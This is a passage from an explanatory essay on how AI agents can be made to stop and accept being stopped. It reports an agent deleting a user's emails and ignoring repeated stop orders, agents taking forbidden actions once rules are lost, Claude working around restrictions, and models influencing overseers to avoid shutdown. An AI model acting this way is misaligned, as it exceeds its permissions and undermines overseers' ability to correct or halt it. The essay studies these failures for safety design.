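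Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, though the researchers had only a cruder contrast for it, based on when the tool really failed. It scored +0.12 without enforcement, within the range of 0.08 to 0.19 that enforcement produced in the open models. But it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. When the tool never worked, enforcement raised its success rate from 40% to 51%. The overall gain, from 63% to 65% on 100 questions, could be due to chance. Better models may need this kind of enforcement less, but one model is weak evidence for that.

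The study has other limits. Most of the models were small, the task was a search with simulated failures, and no action could cause harm or be irreversible. "Stopping" also meant answering from memory, which is closer to finishing a job on weak evidence than to aborting it. In the migration, that would mean deleting the old copy after five failed comparisons. The results are a good reason to have the harness turn a series of judgments into an action, but they don't show how agents would behave when facing a dangerous action.

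### How a stated rule can vanish

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, and she says the instruction was lost (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

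The agent began deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW." It continued, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue called trusting the agent with her real inbox a "rookie mistake."

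The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and may have missed one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later said it remembered her rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because her question repeated the rule and a model may agree with an accusation. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored later messages telling it to stop.

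*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, when the user sent a message such as "continue," it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule and 28 of the 75 where it didn't. When the user restated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the rule therefore explains much of the problem, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it had just read it.

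Stronger models also leave rules out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the harness's prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

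In 44 real coding sessions, compaction summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. A stopping rule is usually an instruction about what not to do. Task scores for the two models with the largest context windows hardly depended on how often compaction happened, so a company that watched only the scores wouldn't notice the loss. Lost rules can't explain when the agents started to cheat in these tests, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

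### What agents do without the rule

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when rules are removed. They ran five models on simulated office and operations tasks, for a total of 1,800 runs. In one task, the user asked the agent to inspect a failed software release and prepare a plan for restoring the previous version, but not to carry it out. If a check failed, the agent was to report the problem and wait for the person in charge. The check always failed, and a tool for restoring the old version then became available.

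The model hy4-preview restored the old version itself when the summary left out the instruction to wait, but asked for approval when an otherwise similar summary kept the instruction. The table shows how often agents took a forbidden action across six tasks, with 300 runs in each cell.

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55% |

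The zeros in the first column are the main argument for enforcement, though they are true almost by definition, since an agent can't take a blocked action no matter what it has forgotten. Pressure to finish raised the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%, a much smaller effect than that of the missing rules.

In ten further tasks, agents took a forbidden action in 62% of runs without the rules and in none with them. The 87% that Bouke cites comes from the four tasks with the highest rates, so 62% is the better overall figure. On those four tasks, agents took no forbidden actions when the shortened text kept the rules, so shortening alone did no harm.

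These figures don't show how often rules disappear in practice, because the researchers deliberately deleted the rules. Without the rule, an agent could not know that the action was forbidden. Some models were cautious anyway. Over the ten tasks, hy4-preview took the forbidden action in 30% of runs, while MiniMax-M2.7 took it in 92%.

A rule stated in words can work very well while the agent still has it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents do more than users ask. In one case, an agent told to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of production passwords. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, compared with 17.1% when they didn't.

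The harness also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% of runs in more permissive products. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

### The case against enforcement

A harness can enforce only what it can detect, and it usually has less information than the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model, called a classifier, checks proposed actions, and the harness blocks any that the classifier rejects. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output. If the agent learns from a command's output that a code repository is public, the classifier may still treat the repository as private.

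The classifier can also be too strict, and may block routine uploads to a company's own code repositories until someone lists them as trusted. Rules that match the text of a command can be too lenient, because they can miss a deletion hidden inside a script. For the migration, removing the agent's delete permission in the database itself would be safer.

Fixed limits can also stop agents that are about to succeed. Zhang and colleagues set their limit at five useless results for tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool instead recovered after five, the enforced rule stopped agents just before the search that would have worked. Enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%.

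Halting a run can do less good than blocking one action. In Bouke's model, a monitor that halts runs adds a fourth way for an attempt to end. In the earlier example of an impossible task, a monitor that halts 3% of attempts lowers the long-run risk from 33% to 17%, but it lowers the risk over six attempts only from 5.6% to 5.2%. Permissions that block half the out-of-bounds actions would lower that six-attempt risk to 2.8%. If the task is possible, the same monitor also reduces the agent's long-run chance of finishing from 62.5% to 45%. A monitor that could tell good runs from bad ones would do better, but the example shows why a company should block a harmful action when it can name that action in advance.

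An outside halt can also strand the task midway, as it would if the harness killed the agent during draining. But enforcement doesn't require such a crude halt. The harness can run a tested recovery procedure, as the migration rule requires, or remove one tool and let the agent continue with the others.

Zhang and colleagues enforced a rule from outside. They gave agents a slower backup search and disabled the main one after five useless results, so the agents could keep working with the backup. When the main tool never worked, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 5% to 22% and Qwen3-8B's from 37% to 48%.

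### Letting the model judge and the harness act

Under the enforced rule in Zhang and colleagues' study, the model judges whether a result is useful, and the harness counts the judgments and acts on them. Another version replaced the question to the model with a simple program that searched the agent's written reasoning for statements such as "this result does not help." For three of the four open models, success stayed within about one percentage point of the version that asked the model directly. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, rarely wrote down a judgment, so the program had little to find.

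A design like this depends on the agent continuing to report its judgments honestly. Training that rewards only finished tasks could teach an agent to leave out the statements that would end its runs. A signal that doesn't rely on the agent's reports helps, where one exists. A program that only counted how many of the question's words appeared in each result did about as well as the agent's own judgment, although unrelated paragraphs are unusually easy to detect.

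Claude Code's harness first applies fixed rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval, without relying on any model's judgment. It then consults a separate model, the classifier, to judge the action. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove a limit stated in conversation, such as an instruction not to upload code before a review, and recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must last. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules that forbid an action apply even in the mode that skips requests for approval.

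The harness can also preserve rules that it can't enforce. Wang and colleagues had a separate model pick out the user's constraints and add them to each summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested, and agents then complied 93% to 96% of the time. The company wrote its stopping rule before the task began, so the harness doesn't need a model to find it and can paste in the exact text after every compaction. A failure rate of several percent would still be too high for the deletion, so the harness should also block it.

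The agent should know about the blocks. If it doesn't, it may treat a refused command as a fault to work around, as Claude did with some restrictions in the incidents that Anthropic reported in October. Unlike a cockpit alert, a block prevents the action, and it can also come with a message that includes the reason and what to do next.

The company could give the agent a stop tool for situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose that during draining the agent reads a message saying that the payroll team needs the old database at 4 a.m., which no fixed trigger covers. The agent can call the tool and give its reason, and the harness reopens the old database using the company's rehearsed procedure. The agent can't use the tool to cancel a stop or approve the deletion, because a mistaken stop only delays the work by a night, while mistakenly lifting one might lose the records.

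## Can an agent be trained to stop and to accept being stopped?

A stop tool is useful only if the agent will use it, and ordinary training can do little to encourage that. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. If the program gives one point for a finished task and nothing for any other result, an agent that stops early always scores zero.

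### What a reward for finishing teaches

Suppose an agent has a chance p of finishing its task, and the trainer gives it c points if it stops. If it continues, it earns p points on average, so it does best by continuing whenever p is greater than c.

| Chance of finishing | No credit for stopping | Credit of 0.4 | Credit of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| 30% | Continue | Stop | Stop |
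| 60% | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| 90% | Continue | Continue | Stop |

If an agent gets no credit for stopping, even a 5% chance of success justifies continuing. A credit of 0.4 leads it to give up tasks it is unlikely to finish and continue the promising ones. A credit of 0.95 is too high, because the agent learns to give up even tasks it would finish nine times in ten.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) takes points away for errors instead. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Leading models rarely declined to answer logic puzzles even with a penalty of 100, which makes sense only if they were almost certain of their answers. Models trained with a particular penalty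 tended to do best when tested with a similar one, so a trainer has to match the penalty to the job.

For the database migration, the right credit is the lowest chance of success at which the company would continue. With the values used earlier, that is 0.93 in general, 0.995 just before the deletion and 0.73 during draining. A trainer who used 0.93 for every task would produce an agent that abandons a lot of ordinary work, where failure does little damage.

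An agent gains nothing by stopping unnecessarily if the trainer gives credit only for justified stops. Suppose the training tasks come in pairs like those in *AgentAbstain*, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, and each right response earns a point. An agent that always stops or always continues earns one point per pair, while one that can tell the versions apart earns two. However, someone has to know the right response to every training task.

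Training a model to be more capable doesn't reliably make it more restrained. In *AgentAbstain*, newer Claude models correctly held back more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back.

### When credit for stopping leads to giving up

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that choosing a sensible credit for stopping isn't enough. They trained a small neural network to solve mazes. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal within 50 steps, 0.4 for going to a safe square that was much easier to reach, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. With two standard training methods, the network soon went to the safe square every time. For one of these methods, they also varied the credit for the safe square. At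 0.1 the network hardly ever used the square, at 0.2 it soon stopped improving, and at every value they tried from 0.3 upward it stopped trying to solve the mazes.

Early in training, the agent solves few mazes, so the safe square is its best choice. Once it always goes there, it has no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues proved that the training signal shrinks toward zero as any one outcome becomes certain.

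Their remedy is to maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the new formula always gives a very low score to an agent that gives up completely. For example, one agent might stop 99.9% of the time and succeed otherwise, while another succeeds 20% of the time, stops 40% and errs 40%. If stopping earns a credit of 0.4, the first agent has the higher average reward, 0.40 against 0.36, so ordinary training favors it. The new formula favors the second agent, which attempts the task more often, scoring it −1.2 against −4.1 for the first.

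The new formula also encourages more attempts at tasks the agent is unlikely to finish. With a credit of 0.8, an agent with a 1% chance of finishing gets the highest average reward by always stopping, but it scores highest under the new formula by still trying about one time in five.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with four billion parameters, using prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious prompt reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. However, the model could solve at most 21% of the problems to begin with, so it lost at least a seventh of its correct answers by stopping. At least about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, although a credit of 0.8 should make answering worthwhile only when the model is at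 least 80% sure. The formula's tolerance of answers that are unlikely to be right may explain this, or the model may have been overconfident on problems harder than those it had trained on.

The caution partly carried over to other subjects. More cautious prompts made the model better at choosing which questions to decline among questions about history, medicine and other fields, many of which were unanswerable.

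They also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where each move uncovers a square and uncovering a mine ends the game. The model succeeded if it cleared the board in 12 turns. Surviving without clearing the board counted as a safe stop.

| Credit for a safe stop | Cleared the board | Hit a mine | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
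| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.5, with a standard training method | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Giving an agent credit for stopping can therefore increase success as well as reduce errors, perhaps because careful play leads to boards that are easier to finish. Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks, and they note that a good fallback can be hard to define. In a maze, the fallback is a marked square, but in a migration it may be a 20-minute recovery procedure that can itself fail.

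*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model give up at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward. The question is then passed on or declined. This is closer to what an agent needs on a long task, because evidence against continuing often appears only after work has begun.

### Accepting a stop from someone else

An agent that is good at deciding when to stop may still object when somebody else tells it to stop. During the migration, the on-call engineer might order a halt for a reason the agent can't check.

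In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues described an agent that cooperates with people who want to correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements:

- The agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
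- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

A goal can work against the first requirement even if the agent has no wish to survive. Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing, would certainly finish if left alone, and faces a 30% chance that someone will halt it. Its expected score is 0.7 points, which rises to 1 if it disables the halt command.

Rewarding the agent for being halted can create the opposite problem. If a halt earned 1.2 points, the agent would do better by provoking one. The agent has a reason to interfere unless being halted and continuing are worth exactly the same to it, and any small change in its prospects would make them unequal.

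Thorstad objects that this reasoning leaves out much of what an agent may care about. An agent that values people's wishes has a reason to obey, and a request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm. This is a fair reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable. But Thorstad discusses halts that prevent a catastrophe, when people would presumably make the danger very clear. An engineer's short message at 3 a.m., when every check has passed, gives the agent much weaker evidence of harm.

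### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

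"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning agent as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, no matter how people interrupt it. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two simple methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation and revise the estimate after every step. The new estimate moves toward one of these targets, where γ is a discount on future rewards:

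Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the robot reaches a doorway where its best action is worth 10, but half the time an operator makes it turn back, which is worth 2. If we leave aside the discount and any immediate reward, reaching the doorway is worth 10 under Q-learning, which uses the value of the best action even when the operator forces a different one. Under Sarsa, which uses the actions the robot actually takes, it is worth 6, the average of 10 and 2. If another route is worth 8, a robot trained with Sarsa will learn to avoid the doorway because people interrupt it there.

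Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the method uses an action the agent would have chosen itself, not the one it was forced to take.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the agent must keep exploring. To allow this exploration, the proof permits halt commands to fail sometimes, though the chance of failure falls toward zero as the agent learns. Such failures would be unacceptable for an agent working on a live database.

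It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Developers often train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly according to its rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies these methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible unless modified.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should plan for these interruptions to minimize the damage, which they say may need a completely different solution. A turnaround time is a scheduled interruption. An agent that acted as though nobody would interrupt it might start draining the database a few minutes before the harness was due to reopen it.

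### No preference about how long a run lasts

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good one-hour run to a bad one-hour run, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Making the two-hour run better doesn't change this, so the method doesn't need the exact balance between stopping and continuing that rewarding an agent for halting requires.

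Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. A trainer can produce this behavior by repeating a situation, hiding the agent's earlier choices from it, and reducing the reward when it picks the same length again. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will act as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down. It should then sacrifice nothing to prevent a shutdown.

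In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first got this behavior from simple agents that moved around a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on choices between short and long runs that earned different numbers of coins. In 1,000 new choices, it picked the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. After ordinary training, the same model picked the best long run every time.

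They also offered the models a chance to increase their expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which would reduce oversight. The ordinary model took it in 91% of cases and the specially trained model in 47%. This is a big reduction, but choosing at random would give about 50%. Thornley's theory predicts that the specially trained model would reliably leave the overseer alone, because doing so gave more reward for any given length of run.

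Cullen and colleagues report a clearer result in another version of the work, where the training reduced the average probability of influencing a shutdown from 62% to 30% in a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% in a Llama model. After training, influencing the shutdown was almost never the most likely choice. But an agent with a 30% chance of interfering at each opportunity would still have about an 83% chance of interfering at least once in five independent opportunities.

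Thorstad mainly objects that the agent loses performance. If a short run collects one coin and a long run collects ten, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while one that chooses between them with equal probability averages 5.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length, as they acknowledge. Thornley replies that in real use every option carries some chance of every run length, so the agent would keep working effectively, much as people make long-term plans without knowing when they will die. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

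Recklessness is a more serious problem for the migration. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down right after, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft pays a dollar more whether or not a shutdown follows. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it, but that would not bring back the customer records if the agent had recklessly deleted the only good copy.

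Thornley also accepts that such an agent might sometimes arrange in advance to resist. For example, it could build a robot that will prevent a shutdown only if some later news is good. After hearing the news, the agent would have no reason to resist, but the robot would carry out the plan. Thornley expects this to be rare because such arrangements use resources. A company could still check whether its agent has left scheduled jobs or helper programs that would keep running after a shutdown.

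### One step from the reward

A reward for finishing gives an agent the strongest reason to avoid halting when it is near the end. Suppose finishing earns one point and each step has a 5% chance of failing the task. Halting for no reward then forfeits an expected 0.13 points with 40 steps left, 0.60 with ten left and 0.95 with one left. This resembles summit fever, but it comes from the reward and doesn't require human psychology.

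A fixed reward for accepting a halt doesn't remove the problem. With a reward of 0.4, the agent would gain from a halt early in the task and lose from one during roughly the last 17 steps. Orseau and Armstrong mention an earlier proposal to compensate an agent for the reward it loses when interrupted. Here, the compensation would have to rise from 0.13 to 0.95 over the task, and a trainer would need a good estimate of the agent's expected reward at every step.

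The Minesweeper experiment gives some evidence about behavior late in a task. The model with no credit for stopping hit mines much more often in the second half of the game, while the model with a credit of 0.5 stayed careful even on the last turn. Arora and colleagues suggest that as time ran out, a safe move earned the first model nothing, while a gamble might still clear the board. The two models had reached different boards, so the difficulty of the remaining squares may explain part of the gap.

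The gambling that Arora and colleagues describe looks more like desperation before a deadline than the pull of a nearby goal. On turn 12, one player may have one square left and another may have ten, and the gambling better fits the player with ten. Still, it is a reason to give any agent that knows its budget credit for stopping safely.

None of these experiments halted an agent one step before it would have earned its whole reward. Researchers could do this by ordering agents, without giving a reason, to stop at random points in otherwise identical tasks. If agents obeyed at step 5 but not at step 39, the training would have failed near the end of the task, where the company most needs them to stop.

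### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish guidance on how they want their models to behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object, and may decline to help with something it considers seriously wrong, but it shouldn't resist a shutdown or use deception or sabotage to get its way.

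In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that during long tasks, waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. When Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test or a refused permission, it should be wary of reasoning that would let it finish some version of the task. Anthropic would much rather Claude report that it can't do the job than get around a safeguard.

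The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. It also requires a highly autonomous agent to have an agreed scope that includes a time to stop, in effect a turnaround time, after which the agent may continue only if someone authorizes it again.

This guidance describes what the developers want, which may differ from what their training rewards. Nine months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic reported Claude's workarounds on real websites.

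## Who should be able to stop the agent or waive its rule?

Even if an agent obeys every order to stop, someone or something has to give the order. In the database example, that could be the on-call engineer, the manager who wants the migration finished or a program watching the run. They don't all need the same powers, because halting a run, restarting it and waiving a triggered rule are separate decisions.

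Restarting means letting the agent continue once someone has dealt with the cause of the stop, while waiving means letting it continue even though the trigger condition still holds. Suppose the comparison finds 412 orders missing from the new database. Someone who reopens the old database stops the migration. An engineer who fixes the copying fault can restart the job the next night. A manager who approves the deletion while the orders are still missing waives the rule.

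Someone who wants to waive a rule can call the trigger a false alarm and describe the decision as a restart. NIST's *Stop Work* (2024), the safety procedure of a US government research agency, guards against this. Staff must stop their own work if they reasonably believe it puts them in imminent danger and they can't remove the danger at once. The line manager then evaluates the concern. If the danger is real, work resumes only after a new or revised hazard review. If the manager finds no danger, they have to explain why, and anyone who still disagrees takes the matter to the Chief Safety Officer. When the safety office has stopped the work, only the Chief Safety Officer can lift the order.

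### Who could hold these powers

| Candidate | Information | Speed | Stake in finishing | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Has seen most of the run, but may have lost early instructions | Immediate | High, if its training rewarded finishing | None |
| The user, here the manager | Knows what the task is for, but sees little of the run | Hours, if asleep | High | Answers for the project |
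| The operator, here the on-call engineer | Can inspect the systems | Minutes | Moderate | Answers for outages |
| A second model | Sees what the harness passes to it | Seconds | Low, but may share the agent's blind spots | None |
| An independent monitor, such as a records officer | Knows what a loss would mean, but less about the work | Minutes to days | Low | Answers for losses, rarely for delays |
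| The developer | Knows the model's faults, but not this database | Seconds if automatic, otherwise days | Wants satisfied customers | Contracts, courts and reputation |
| A regulator | Mostly reports after the event | Weeks or months | None | Courts and legislators |

Only software is fast enough to stop a single bad command, so the agent, a second model and the harness should all be able to halt the run. A regulator can't stop a run in time, but it can require a company to give somebody else that power. Deciding who should be able to waive the rule is harder, because the people who know most about the task usually want it finished.

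### Why an agent might welcome a veto

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. Their agent wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human approve or veto it. If the human approves only good actions, proposing lets the agent keep the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones.

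Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, which is 8 more than booking without giving Alice a veto.

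Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so the veto adds only 0.5.

Alice may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking in the first case is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 + 0.4 × ε × (−20) = 18 − 26ε

In the second case, the same calculation gives 40.5 − 41ε. The table shows how much asking adds compared with booking at once.

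| Alice's error rate | Gain if Rob is unsure | Gain if Rob is confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| 1% | +7.7 | +0.1 |
| 2% | +7.5 | −0.3 |
| 10% | +5.4 | −3.6 |
| 30% | +0.2 | −11.8 |
| 40% | −2.4 | −15.9 |

When Rob is unsure, he should ask unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time, but when he is confident, that threshold drops to about 1.2%. This is awkward for long tasks, because an agent that has finished 39 steps without trouble may be very confident about the 40th. It would then see the least value in a veto just before the deletion.

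Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If β is 10, the human wrongly approves an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but an action worth −50 only 0.7% of the time. The formula doesn't describe a tired engineer who approves every request, however harmful.

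Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't be able to switch an agent off. For example, a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car is a poor judge of its driving, and the car has good information about what it should do. A designer could strengthen an agent's incentive to defer by increasing its uncertainty about what it should do, but they found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

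### Replies to the off-switch game

An agent can be confident because of a bug. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes an agent with a 10% chance of having an error in its reward function that it doesn't know about. In half of the cases with an error, the agent ignores an order to shut down and loses the human 50 points. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points, while the human can gain at most 2, so no set of instructions makes using the agent worthwhile. If the programmers hard-code the shutdown command, the human can expect to gain 0.9 points. However, a faulty agent may still find a way to avoid reaching the point where anyone can use the command.

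Neth adds that the agent's starting beliefs determine whether it defers. Specifying the right beliefs about human preferences may be just as hard as specifying the preferences exactly, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also avoid asking, because the answer could mislead it.

According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), an agent that works out what a person wants can do better than one that follows every order, if the person sometimes errs. But an agent whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, so one that had never learned why companies keep old records might wrongly overrule the engineer.

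Another difficulty is that the agent and the human may know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and only the agent knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
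|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human does best by approving only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the agent runs the old code immediately and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75, so the best policy sometimes bypasses the human even though the human makes no mistakes.

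Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make the decision alone. This is a good argument for detailed handover messages. Passing on more information, but not all of it, is less reliable because it sometimes makes it best for the agent to defer less.

The original result also requires that asking not reduce the human's payoff. In the hotel example, the confident Rob has no reason to ask if the question lowers Alice's payoff by more than 0.5 in lost time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes this burden in a longer game. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check its work. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the agent can't benefit from acting more independently if doing so makes the human worse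 off.

In a test of the idea with two language models, one of which played the human, safety violations fell. But the human in this game can't intervene unless the agent asks. That would work poorly for the database deletion, where the main worry is an agent that sees no need to ask. The off-switch game gives designers a reason to build agents that respect a veto, but the company should still have a halt command that works whatever the agent believes.

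### Boards that watch clinical trials

Clinical trials often have people with no stake in the result watch for danger. These experts form a data monitoring committee, which reviews results as they accumulate. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for drug and device companies, recommends that the committee be independent of the sponsor, which is responsible for the trial. The committee is often the only group that can compare how patients on each treatment are doing while the trial is running.

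Even so, the committee only advises. The sponsor decides whether to end a trial, as the National Law Review notes. Sponsors can make the committee's advice harder to ignore by setting limits beforehand and reporting when they don't follow the advice. The plan for one cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, does both. The trial ends after its first 80 patients if fewer than half of the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if major complications are at least 20% higher in that group. The steering committee, which runs the trial, makes the final decision, but it notifies an ethics committee whenever it doesn't follow the monitors' advice.

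Other trials use a statistical limit. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes one for a trial of ventilator settings. The monitors compared death rates after 172 and 344 patients had died. The limit was reached if the death rate was higher under the new settings and chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time if both settings were equally safe. A strict limit like this prevents many false stops, but it also lets a trial continue while the evidence of harm is only suggestive.

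Some monitors withhold the details from the people who want to finish. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the steering committee learns only whether the monitors recommend continuing. A manager who heard only "stop" couldn't argue that 412 missing orders are too few to matter, but also couldn't point out that they were test orders. The company should therefore show the details to an engineer who doesn't depend on the project.

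Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work overstate its benefit by about 30% on average, according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*. This can happen even in well-run trials, because a lucky run of results makes an early stop more likely.

### Rockets, worksites and fighter jets

A range safety officer can destroy a rocket that goes outside limits set before the flight. The officer works for the launch range, not the customer who wants a satellite in orbit, and the customer can't waive the limits during the flight. Destroying a rocket is irreversible, so the officer needs a clear trigger and very reliable tracking. On many newer rockets, software applies the limits automatically. An agent rarely needs such a drastic halt, and a company that can restore its database to a safe state should accept more false stops than a launch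 range would.

Industrial worksites let nearly everyone stop work, but workers don't always do so. A survey cited in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* found that many employees fear retaliation for stopping work. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018), focus groups of gas industry workers described social and practical obstacles as well as personal reluctance, so written authority alone isn't enough to ensure that workers use it.

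*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a study in which a researcher spent three months inside a water company and rode along with six repair crews. The researcher found that the crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They found this easy because they saw it as choosing the best way to get the job done. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to stop, since the next crew would probably face the same problem.

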